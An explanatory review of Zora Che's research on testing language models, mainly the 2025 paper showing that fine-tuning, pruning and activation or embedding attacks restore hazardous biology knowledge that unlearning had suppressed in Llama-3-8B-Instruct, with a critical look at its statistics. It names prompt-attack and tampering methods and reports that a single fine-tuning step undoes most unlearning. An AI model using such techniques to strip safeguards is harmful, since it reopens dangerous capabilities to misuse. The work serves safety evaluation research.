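# Zora Che on testing language models by altering their weights

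## Zora Che and the limits of testing a model through its prompts

Zora Che is a machine learning researcher at the University of Maryland, College Park. As a lead author, she has studied how to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for abilities that their developers have tried to suppress. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argued in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that evaluators who want to learn whether a model could help someone misuse biology should not only type prompts and read the replies, but also alter the model's internal numbers and check whether the dangerous ability comes back.

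The paper has fifteen authors. Che is listed first, and she led the project with Stephen Casper of MIT. The others work at universities, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the safety lab Apollo Research and Haize Labs, a company that attacks models to find their weaknesses. Che and colleagues note that governments are building model evaluations into their rules for AI, and give examples from the United States, the European Union and China, among others. They also note that developers still often miss overtly harmful behaviour before release. A regulator that relies on a test needs to know what a clean result means.

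### Career and other research

Che has a BA in mathematics and computer science from Boston University. She described herself in January 2025, in a biography for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, as a PhD student at Maryland who wants to build AI systems that "support human agency in complex settings". The foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, chose her for its first group of sixteen fellows, from 177 applications. She has also been a scholar in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety, and both she and Casper list it as an affiliation on the tampering paper.

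Her other papers, all co-written with Furong Huang of Maryland, deal mostly with copyright and supervision. *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can lead a model to reproduce copyrighted text by slipping small fragments of a work into its training data, even when the model never trained on the work itself. Existing defences largely failed against this. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che, An and colleagues, 2024) examined watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. It found that watermarking can keep a model from producing copyrighted text but also makes it harder to establish which copyrighted texts the developer trained on. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is about weak-to-strong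 training, in which weaker models supervise a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. It combined several weak models token by token, each addressing the shortcomings of the ones before, and reported gains of up to 6% for the weak supervisors and about 3% for the strong students.

Che's project at MATS with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner was on a different subject, how accurately language models judge what they know and how well they predict what other models know. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* puts the funding for her and a second scholar, Jinyeop Song, at $34,147. In July 2025 both were still aiming to publish. The publication list of Kleiman-Weiner's Computational Minds and Machines Lab, whose newest entries date from 2025, includes a paper by Song on measuring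 the power of language model agents but none by Che.

### Weights, activations and suppressed abilities

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. Che and colleagues derived every model they tested from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights. When a user types a prompt, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a row of numbers. The model's layers process these rows in order. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes on the results, which are called activations. The final output is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations are computed anew each time.

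Developers set a model's weights by training it. They first train it to predict an enormous body of text, which normally includes a lot of biology and chemistry, some of it open to misuse. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In refusal training, which is one kind of fine-tuning, the examples show harmful requests and polite refusals. The model learns to decline such requests, but it still has the knowledge it would need to comply.

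Unlearning is more ambitious, because developers want the model to do no better than guessing on a chosen subject and to remain as good as before at everything else. They typically train on two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. They then judge the outcome by the model's answers, but a model that has lost the knowledge can give the same answers on an ordinary test as one that has only stopped showing it. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Casper (2025) said there was by then a consensus that safety training leaves the second kind of model, which behaves well outwardly but has harmful capabilities that can resurface after an attack or a modification.

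An attacker can try to bring such a capability back in three ways. In an input-space attack, the attacker searches for prompts by hand, with the help of another language model, or with an algorithm that swaps tokens until the harmful answer appears. A latent-space attack leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. A weight-space attack changes the weights, by fine-tuning the model again or by deleting some of them. Che and colleagues call the attacks on activations and on weights "model tampering". Tampering differs from prompting in what the attacker changes, not in how much the attacker can see. Some prompt searches also need the weights, to calculate which token to swap next, but they still produce text that anyone could type.

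### Why a clean result from prompting proves little

Let h(M, x) be how harmful model M's reply to prompt x is. An evaluator wants to know the worst case, W(M), which is the largest value of h(M, x) over all possible prompts. But the evaluator can only measure the largest value over the prompts that somebody tried, which is a lower bound on W(M). One harmful reply proves that the model can produce them, but if a long search finds none, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

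Testers cannot try every possible prompt. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10^102 such strings, against a usual estimate of about 10^80 particles. Random sampling does not help much either. If ten thousand randomly drawn prompts produced no harmful reply, testers could be fairly confident that fewer than about three in ten thousand prompts of that sort would produce one. But an attacker does not choose prompts at random and needs only one that works.

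A second weakness of prompt-only testing is that some people can do more to a model than prompt it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and fine-tune it. Evaluators should therefore test such a model by fine-tuning it too, but Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both of which it released openly, did not include tampering. Closed models can sometimes be altered as well, because thieves could steal the weights and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Xiangyu Qi and others removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

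### The safety margin

Che and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from engineering, which is to test language models under more stress than they are likely to face in use. Engineers design buildings to hold several times the expected load because their estimates will sometimes be wrong. A floor that should carry ten tonnes and gives way only at thirty has a safety factor of three. Similarly, if a capability stays suppressed even when the evaluator can change the model's weights, a user who can only write prompts will presumably not be able to elicit it.

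Part of this inference follows from logic. An attacker who can tamper with a model can also leave it alone and just prompt it, so the worst behaviour that tampering and prompting together could produce is at least as bad as W(M). But evaluators don't find the worst possible tampering attack, any more than they find the worst possible prompt. They try some attacks and record the worst behaviour they find. This is again a lower bound, now on the worst behaviour from tampering and prompting together, so it could be above or below W(M). Only experiments can show whether it is usually above.

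The comparison with buildings is also loose, because a thirty-tonne load is just more of the same thing as a ten-tonne load, while fine-tuning is a different kind of test from prompting. Fine-tuning may reach a capability by a route that no prompt could take, and Che and colleagues list the possibly limited "mechanistic similarity" of the two sorts of attack among the limitations of their work. The closest equivalent to a heavier load is probably an attack on the embeddings, the rows of numbers into which the software first turns the tokens. A prompt can supply only the rows that belong to real tokens, so every prompt is a special case of an embedding attack, which can supply any numbers.

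Testing a model by altering its weights can also overstate its risk. A closed model might reveal dangerous knowledge after an hour of fine-tuning even though no prompt would ever elicit it. Its developer would then delay a release, or damage the model's other abilities, to guard against something that users cannot do. This seems justified for knowledge that could help somebody start an epidemic, but less clearly so for milder harms, where a false alarm may do more damage than the harm itself.

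### Two questions for two kinds of model

This raises two questions, and Che and colleagues tie each to its own threat model, an assumption about who the attacker is and what that person can do.

One thing that altering a model's weights can test is how vulnerable the model is to tampering. This matters wherever an attacker might be able to change the weights, as in open-weight models, models that customers can fine-tune through a company's service, and models that might leak. The evaluator does what an attacker would do, so if fine-tuning brings back the suppressed knowledge, the safeguard has failed, and no theory about prompts is needed to show it. In the paper's experiments, a few steps of fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning.

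The other question is whether evaluators can use tampering to learn about prompts that nobody has thought of yet. This concerns every model, including closed ones whose users never have access to the weights, and it needs a different sort of evidence. A successful fine-tuning attack on a closed model does not by itself show that the model is dangerous. It is informative only if models that resist tampering also tend to resist new prompts, which can only be checked by comparing many models. Since unforeseen attacks are not available for testing, Che and colleagues substituted prompt attacks that had not been used to train the defences, along with some from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the authors could not see. They found that the success of several tampering attacks correlates with the success of prompt attacks to a useful degree.

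One could accept the case for tampering tests on open models and reject it for closed ones. Someone who doubts that fine-tuning and prompting exploit the same weaknesses still has good reason to test an open-weight model by fine-tuning it before its release.

### From latent adversarial training to the 2025 paper

The idea grew out of a defence that Casper had worked on for some years, called latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on those prompts. In the latent version, an algorithm instead looks at each step for a small change to the model's activations, within a fixed limit, that pushes the model as far as possible towards the bad behaviour. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. Many different prompts may cause misbehaviour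 through similar internal states. If so, a defence against those states should also cover prompts that the developers never saw.

In the FAR.AI talk, Casper recalled that the method improved the numbers but did not solve the problem as he had hoped, and he put it aside for a while. It did give him the idea that the same manipulations could serve as a test. By 2024 he was arguing that evaluators should attack activations and weights even for models behind a closed interface, and he cited the engineer's safety factor as justification. The link between tampering and unforeseen prompts was then a hypothesis that still needed testing.

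Che, Casper and colleagues presented their first results in 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, they tested eight ways of removing harmful capabilities against five input-space attacks and five tampering attacks, which they then called "manipulation" attacks. The preprint of February 2025 added Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal of the UK AI Security Institute and Aidan Ewart of Haize Labs to the original twelve authors. It also added a sixth tampering attack and nine more models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and its wider subject changed "LLM Unlearning" in the title to "LLM Capabilities". Both organisations supplied private attacks, which tested the claim about unforeseen prompts more rigorously than the workshop paper's ten attacks could.

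The final version came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later in 2025. In the preprint's abstract, Che and colleagues had written that input-output evaluations "cannot evaluate" realistic risks from open-weight models. They changed this to "cannot fully evaluate" in the journal version, which is more accurate because people who download a model can also just prompt it.

Casper has since drawn bolder conclusions than those in the paper. In mid-2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that their coming models might cross thresholds for biological risk, he told the FAR.AI audience that tamper resistance might be among the biggest priorities for research on safeguards. He reasoned that if a model has a harmful capability, fine-tuning draws it out at least as well as any other known method, so a closed model's resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples would provide the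 basis of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy. For open-weight models, he claimed only that such resistance could show that a release is probably no worse than what people can already get. In the paper, Che and colleagues present tampering as a complement to prompt attacks and concede that it is not yet clear how best to turn evaluation results into recommendations.

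## How fine-tuning brings back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed

Che and colleagues ran most of their tests on models that had gone through unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each time training on 1,600 excerpts from biology papers to be unlearned and up to 1,600 excerpts from Wikipedia to be retained. They saved eight copies at even intervals during each run, so the collection includes models from early in unlearning through to the end. They also included a model released by the inventors of a method called TAR, which brought the total to 65.

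Che and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that somebody could misuse. The original model scored 0.70, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

### Eight ways of suppressing knowledge

Two of the methods work on what the model writes. Gradient difference (GradDiff), the bluntest method, trains the model to get better at predicting the text it should retain and worse at predicting the text it should forget. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to write about the subject like someone who knows nothing about it.

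Five methods work on the activations instead. RMU disturbs the activations for harmful text while preserving those for harmless text. RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training, Casper's earlier defence. Representation noising (RepNoise) makes the activations for harmful text resemble random noise, and representation rerouting (RR) turns them at right angles to their original direction. K-FADE (called PB&J in earlier versions of the paper) searches for directions in the activations whose removal most reduces the model's performance on the forbidden subject and least affects everything else.

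The last method, TAR, simulates a small fine-tuning attack at each step of training, then adjusts the weights so that the attack would have failed. RepNoise was also designed to resist fine-tuning, so two of the eight methods were meant to withstand the kind of attack that Che and her co-authors then ran.

### Eleven attacks

The five input-space attacks all add text to the test questions. GCG and AutoPrompt choose which tokens to swap by calculating how each swap would affect the answers. BEAST builds its text from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. In a variant of PAIR, a second language model proposes an addition, then proposes another based on how well the first worked. The researchers wrote the fifth by hand. They also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many worked examples, but neither succeeded, so they left both out.

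One of the six tampering attacks alters the embeddings and another alters the activations at an early layer, both without changing the weights. A third, pruning, deletes the 15% of weights that contribute least by a standard measure. The other three are kinds of fine-tuning: LoRA on biology papers, full fine-tuning (which changes all the weights) on biology papers, and benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. The biology papers came sometimes from the hazardous collection and sometimes from a harmless one.

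Every attack had to be universal, so the same added text or the same altered weights had to work for the whole test. This rule matters because an attack tailored to one question can force a model to pick option B even if it knows nothing about the subject, while a single change that raises accuracy across many questions has to draw on something the model knows.

### The unlearning score

A model that had forgotten everything would pass any test of unlearning. Che and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other abilities from the loss of dangerous knowledge:

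unlearning score = [(B − B′) − (U − U′)] / (B − 0.25)

B is the original model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio and B′ is the unlearned model's. U and U′ are the two models' general abilities, each measured as a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers, counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. Dividing by B − 0.25 scales the result so that 1 means the model is guessing on the subject it was meant to unlearn and has lost no general ability.

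RR did best, with a score of about 0.96, or (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26, while its general ability fell only from 0.6525 to 0.6425. TAR suppressed almost as much biology knowledge, with accuracy falling from 0.70 to 0.28, but it scored only 0.09, or (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, because its general ability dropped by 0.38. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and random output scores 0.10. Che and her co-authors report that TAR and GradDiff models often struggled with basic fluency.

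Because the score describes a model that nobody has attacked yet, it rewards hiding knowledge as much as removing it.

### What the attacks recovered

For each unlearning method, Che and colleagues took the copy with the highest unlearning score and recorded its accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack, after the most successful prompt attack, and after the most successful tampering attack. They published these results and 64 of the models.

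| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| K-FADE (PB&J) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
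| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

An evaluator using only prompts would have thought RR nearly perfect, since the best of five attacks raised the model's accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.28. Tampering raised it to 0.66, recovering about nine tenths of what unlearning had removed. If the formula is recalculated with that accuracy, assuming the model's other abilities stayed the same, RR's unlearning score falls from 0.96 to about 0.07. ELM had the second-best score, and tampering restored its accuracy fully, to 0.71.

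RMU held out best among the methods that left the model usable, and it still rose by 31 points. RepNoise rose by 36 despite its inventors' intentions. Only TAR resisted, but a model that can barely write a coherent answer has little left to protect. (The figures for TAR do not quite agree. In the table its best result is 8 points above its starting level, while the text of the paper has one of nine fine-tuning runs raising it by more than 10.)

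Fine-tuning also worked quickly. In one run, a single update to the weights, using 64 excerpts of harmless biology, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. No method had lowered accuracy by more than 46 points, so one update undid more than half of the unlearning for those six.

A lack of computing does not explain why the prompt attacks did worse. GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, each of which runs the model once to get its predictions, and AutoPrompt took half as many. The attacks on embeddings and activations needed 600 forward passes and as many backward passes, which calculate how to change the numbers. Pruning needed 224 forward passes and fine-tuning, by the authors' count, no more than 16 in each direction. Che and colleagues caution that passes are an imperfect measure because the texts differed in length. A fine-tuning pass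 also handles many excerpts at once, but even the longest runs went through fewer than a thousand excerpts in total, so by a fairer count fine-tuning would still use far less computing than GCG.

### Was it really sixteen steps?

In the journal abstract, Che and colleagues write that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. In the body of the paper they go further, and state that all their fine-tuning runs on unlearned models stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples. The table of settings in the arXiv text contradicts this. It lists nine runs, of which five used 64 examples and took between 1 and 16 steps. The other four used 400 examples, and three of them took 50 steps and one 25. (The 25 is probably a slip for 50, judging by the batch size and the number of passes over the data in the same row.)

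A single fine-tuning step reversed most of the unlearning for six of the eight methods, which supports a version of the headline claim that unlearning can be undone within 16 steps. The larger recoveries are less certain evidence. The results table gives each model's best score without identifying the run that produced it, so RR's 0.66 and ELM's 0.71 may have taken 50 steps. The only benign run also took 50 steps, so its results can't support the 16-step claim.

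I doubt this matters much in practice. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a study of how to test safeguards against tampering, papers that propose such defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps, though in outside tests the best lasted several hundred. Fifty steps is far fewer than either figure.

### Does fine-tuning revive the knowledge or teach it again?

A more serious objection is that fine-tuning may have taught the models new biology instead of restoring suppressed knowledge. They answered more biology questions correctly after training on some biology papers, as one would expect of a model learning the subject from scratch.

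Whether fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge or teaches it anew makes a limited difference for open-weight models, because the attacker ends up with the knowledge either way. However, an attacker who has to supply hazardous papers could have used them on any other model too, in which case the failed unlearning is not really to blame. The distinction is crucial for undiscovered prompts, because a prompt cannot bring out knowledge that is no longer in the model unless the prompt contains it.

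The runs on hazardous papers cannot show whether fine-tuning restored suppressed knowledge or taught it again, because they used the same collection that the model had just unlearned. The one-step run is better evidence. Its 64 excerpts had at most 512 tokens each, or under 33,000 in total, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. It seems unlikely that a model could learn enough from one update on so little harmless text to gain 25 points on questions about hazardous biology. Still, harmless biology can be related to hazardous biology, so some excerpts may have contained facts that helped.

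The original model provides a rough check, because the best tampering attack raised its score only from 0.70 to 0.71. The papers therefore taught it almost nothing that the test covers. But if it already knew what was in them, they could still have taught something to a model that had truly forgotten that material.

Benign fine-tuning avoids most of these doubts, since general Wikipedia articles are a poor way to learn about pathogens. But it is least informative about the biggest recoveries. Che and colleagues found that its results followed the pattern of the simpler prompt attacks, not that of fine-tuning on biology.

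Other researchers have found the same thing with cleaner controls. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, could "jog" the memory of unlearned language models with a small amount of text only loosely related to what the models had unlearned. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers, where it is practical to train a comparison model that never saw the images in question. After unlearning, accuracy on those images was around 50%. Fine-tuning on the other images alone brought it back to nearly 100%, but the comparison model stayed at 50%. The extra training hadn't taught the models about the unlearned images, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept the information. Image classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, however.

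Pruning also rules out the possibility that the model was taught the knowledge again, because deleting weights adds no facts. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, describes pruning models that had each been unlearned with one of three methods. With 30% of their weights removed, all three recovered nearly all of the suppressed knowledge. The model unlearned with GradDiff got better at other tasks after losing 20% of its weights, so a developer who pruned it to save money might notice only the improvement.

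### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The most direct test on language models came a few months before Che's preprint. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that the speed of recovery proves little by itself, because nobody knows how many steps a model would need if the knowledge were gone. They therefore looked for facts that are no help in guessing one another. For example, you can't work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 from the date of another event.

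A developer first makes the model unlearn a set of facts. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on four fifths of them (628 questions in the main experiments) and tests it on the other 157, which were not used in fine-tuning. If the model now answers those correctly, it must have kept that knowledge through the unlearning.

Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B and tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They tested these on dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They measured a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, on facts left out of that retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on the same facts after the same retraining. This rate was at least 88% for every method on facts the model had learned in its original training,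 as long as the unlearning had not done much damage to the model's other abilities.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that only guesses still gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scores 0.70, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 0.62, which is about four fifths of the way from guessing back to the original score.

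Deeb and Roger also checked that the procedure does not find hidden knowledge where there is none. They made up random names and birthdays, took a model that had never seen them, and retrained it on some of them. Its best score on the remaining birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing. When they first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, the results depended on the method. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, which is close to guessing. So unlearning can apparently remove some things. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a late round of fine-tuning is less deeply embedded, and they warn that researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts will overestimate how well it works. Llama 3 learned its biology during its original training, and unlearning did badly on knowledge of that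 kind.

RepNoise, one of the methods that Che and her co-authors used, did no better here. After a wide search over training settings, the attack recovered as much from a RepNoise model as fine-tuning did from the original model. The procedure works for separate facts, but not for a skill such as programming, which nobody can split into independent pieces. It could also miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place, since recovering some facts would then not help recover the others.

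*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning leaves the suppressed facts where they are and adds a single inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks them all when the forbidden subject comes up. Fine-tuning on any of the facts would then weaken the inhibitor and bring back the rest too. This hypothesis would explain why one fine-tuning step on harmless biology could bring back so much. It would also mean that a prompt might get the same result if it could keep the inhibitor from switching on.

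## Whether tampering predicts which prompts will work

Evaluators want to know how likely it is that some undiscovered prompt can bring back suppressed knowledge. Che and colleagues claim that models that are more vulnerable to certain tampering attacks also tend to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. They also claim that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate, because it usually brings out at least as much of the suppressed capability as the best known prompt does.

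An estimate can be cautious without being informative. A bathroom scale that always reads ten kilos too high never understates anyone's weight but still ranks people correctly. A scale stuck at 200 kilos gives even more cautious readings, but they don't show who is heavier.

### Eleven attacks in three dimensions

Che and colleagues start from a table with a row for each of the 65 unlearned models and a column for each of the eleven attacks. Each cell shows how many points that attack added to that model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. If the attacks had nothing in common, knowing a model's results on ten of them would not help predict its result on the eleventh.

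Principal component analysis measures how much the eleven attacks have in common. Each model is a point in a space with eleven axes, one per attack. The analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction, or component, is a fixed mixture of the eleven attacks. If the points lay close to a plane, two components would describe them almost completely.

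Before running the analysis, Che and her co-authors subtracted each column's average and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, so that models that unlearned more successfully would count for more. The best RR model, which scored 0.96, therefore has about ten times the influence of the best TAR model, which scored 0.09. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. Che and her colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

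The figure is less impressive than it sounds. The success rates of the five prompt attacks correlate with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97, so their five columns hold little more information than one. The published procedure also includes no step to put the columns on a common scale, and principal component analysis gives more weight to columns with a larger spread. Suppose that the gains from the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology had a standard deviation of 12 points across models, and the gains from the other nine attacks 3 points. Three components would then account for about 80% of the variation even if the attacks were uncorrelated. The real spreads are surely different, but probably just as unequal. Among the best models from each method, the most successful prompt attack gained between 1 and 14 points and the most successful tampering attack between 8 and 47. The first component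 mainly separates the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology from everything else, as one would expect if their columns dominated the table.

Che and colleagues also infer from the correlations that tampering attacks probe models through different mechanisms than prompts do, because tampering attacks correlate less consistently, and generally more weakly, with prompt attacks and with each other. This is compatible with the inference that the mechanisms are shared if they overlap in part, but neither analysis looks inside a model. The researchers did briefly test one internal explanation. They checked whether unlearning that changed the rank of the activations more (roughly, the number of independent directions the activations occupy) was also harder or easier to undo, and they report that it was neither.

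### The tampering attacks that follow prompts

The success of four of the six tampering attacks (embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning, and benign fine-tuning) correlated with the success of prompt attacks. When the researchers grouped the attacks by how similarly the models responded to them, pruning and benign fine-tuning were next to the prompt attacks that do not calculate which tokens to swap. LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers did not closely resemble the prompt attacks or each other.

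These correlations rest on fewer than 65 independent cases. Almost all the models are copies saved at eight points in each of eight training runs, and each copy is the previous one with more unlearning. This can produce a correlation by itself. Copies saved early have lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much, while later copies have lost more, so any two attacks that work at all will both restore more. Weighting the models by unlearning score makes the early copies count for little, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

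Che and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the points are not independent. They still report p-values, which normally give the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong, but they use them only for "geometric intuition" and not for a formal test. That is fair, but it makes the "p values near zero" in the text much weaker evidence than a reader might assume.

### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

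For the second claim, the researchers compared the better of two attacks, LoRA and full fine-tuning, with the best of the five prompt attacks on the same model. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

Tampering often recovered much more than prompts did, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is to prompts. Prompts recovered 1 point from the best K-FADE model and 8 from the best RMU model, while tampering recovered 33 and 31. An evaluator who used tampering to rank these two models by their vulnerability to prompts would have put them in the wrong order. No attack in the paper clearly both correlates with the success of prompts and provides the cautious estimate.

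The comparison may also have somewhat favored fine-tuning. For GCG and AutoPrompt, Che and colleagues ran attacks built for each model and also tried prompts built for other models. They report the mean unless they say otherwise, whereas a real attacker would keep the best prompt.

If the 65 models were independent, 64 successes out of 65 would be strong evidence, because one could be 95% confident that the true rate of exceptions is below about 7%. But if the independent cases are the eight unlearning methods, even eight successes out of eight would only put the rate below about 31% with the same confidence.

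More cases would not guarantee that fine-tuning exceeds the worst any prompt could do, because nobody has measured that worst case. A wide margin over five known prompt attacks makes it more plausible, but a better prompt attack could narrow or reverse that margin.

### A private attack and a second biology test

Most of the authors could not see the UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attack, so it imitates an unforeseen attack better than five well-known methods that the researchers only left out of the training. They ran the private attack with the same data and approach as the other prompt attacks.

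Both claims held up less well against the private attack. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated clearly with its success, but the correlations were weaker overall. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. That still looks like a high rate, but this single unfamiliar attack produced five exceptions, while the best of five familiar attacks had produced one. Because the attack is private, outsiders can't judge how different it is from the public ones, or whether the exceptions all come from one unlearning method.

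The institute also supplied its own test of hazardous biology knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio correlates with scores on this second test at 0.64, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the other, with or without tampering. To remove this effect, Che and colleagues first predicted each model's score on the institute's test from its WMDP-Bio accuracy. They then checked whether the gains from tampering on WMDP-Bio predicted the remaining errors. The correlations were weak except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

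This seriously limits the method's use on real models. Regulators want to know whether a model could help with dangerous work, and multiple-choice scores matter to them only as evidence of that. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and retests it on WMDP-Bio apparently learns little about how it would do on a different measure of the same danger.

### What tampering adds to a forecast

An evaluator will normally have run some prompt attacks already, so the practical question is whether tampering adds information to their results. Che and colleagues used linear regression, which predicts one number as a weighted sum of others. From the results of a few attacks, they predicted how much the most successful of six other prompt attacks (the five public ones and the institute's) would gain on a model. They fitted each formula on copies from seven unlearning methods and tested it on copies from the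 eighth. This deals with much of the dependence among copies, because no copy from the tested method was used in the fitting.

With four attacks as predictors, including tampering raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. (The text gives these as values of r. The appendix reports gains of 0.05 to 0.1 in R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and the two numbers would fit that range whether they are r or R².)

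Even this modest gain may be partly luck. The 0.77 comes from the best set of prompt attacks and the 0.83 from the best set drawn from all attacks. The researchers left out one prompt attack at a time, which left five prompt attacks and only five ways to choose four of them as predictors. Adding six tampering attacks makes 330 ways. The best of the 330 sets can't do worse than the best of the five, because the 330 include those five, and with so many more sets, some may do better by chance.

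The appendix also lists the five most accurate sets of three attacks, and Che and colleagues point out that each contains at least one tampering attack. However, 200 of the 220 possible sets contain one, so five sets picked at random would all contain one about three times in five. Che and colleagues call such predictors very accurate. The best set's typical error was around 4.5 percentage points, assuming that the printed "0.0453%" is a fraction with a stray percent sign. That is larger than the gain from the best public prompt attack on five of the eight best models, which was 2 points or less.

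The researchers reasonably argue that tampering could improve predictions for a truly new attack more than it did in their tests. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest prompt attacks, correlate at 0.88, so when the researchers left one out, the formula could still use the other. A new attack might not resemble any known attack so closely. But the private attack is the closest thing to a test of this argument, and tampering correlated less well with that attack than with the public ones.

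Tampering helped to predict the worst-case success of prompt attacks, but did not consistently help to predict their average success. Che and colleagues hypothesize that prompt attacks predict one another best because they are so alike, while tampering helps to anticipate extremes because it works differently. Their results fit this hypothesis. An evaluator who only wants to know how a model will fare against typical prompt attacks can probably do without tampering.

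### Nine models and a longer conversation

To see whether the findings extend beyond unlearning, the researchers ran similar experiments on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had gone through refusal training, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with anything. An automated grader scored how far each model complied. Fine-tuning attacks with at most 64 examples and 16 steps worked on all eight refusal-trained models.

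Three components accounted for 96% of the variation in this smaller table, but this is weak evidence because the table has only nine rows. Once the averages are subtracted, eight components always describe nine rows completely, and three would account for around 70% of the variation on average if the cells held random numbers of similar spread. The first component is slightly more informative, because every attack has the same sign in it, so a model that resists one attack tends to resist the others.

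Fine-tuning still gave a cautious estimate of prompt attacks' success on models with refusal training, beating the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which already complies when asked directly and so had no safeguard to remove. But tampering and prompt success were no longer clearly correlated. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only nine models. They may well be right, since with nine points a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

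They then tried Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that uses a conversation of several turns instead of a single prompt. This time the pattern was reversed, and tampering correlated well with Cascade's success but did not tend to exceed it. The correlation deserves the same caution as the earlier lack of one, because it is based on the same nine models. One of these is the uncensored version, from which no attack could gain much, and a single unusual point can create a correlation in so small a sample.

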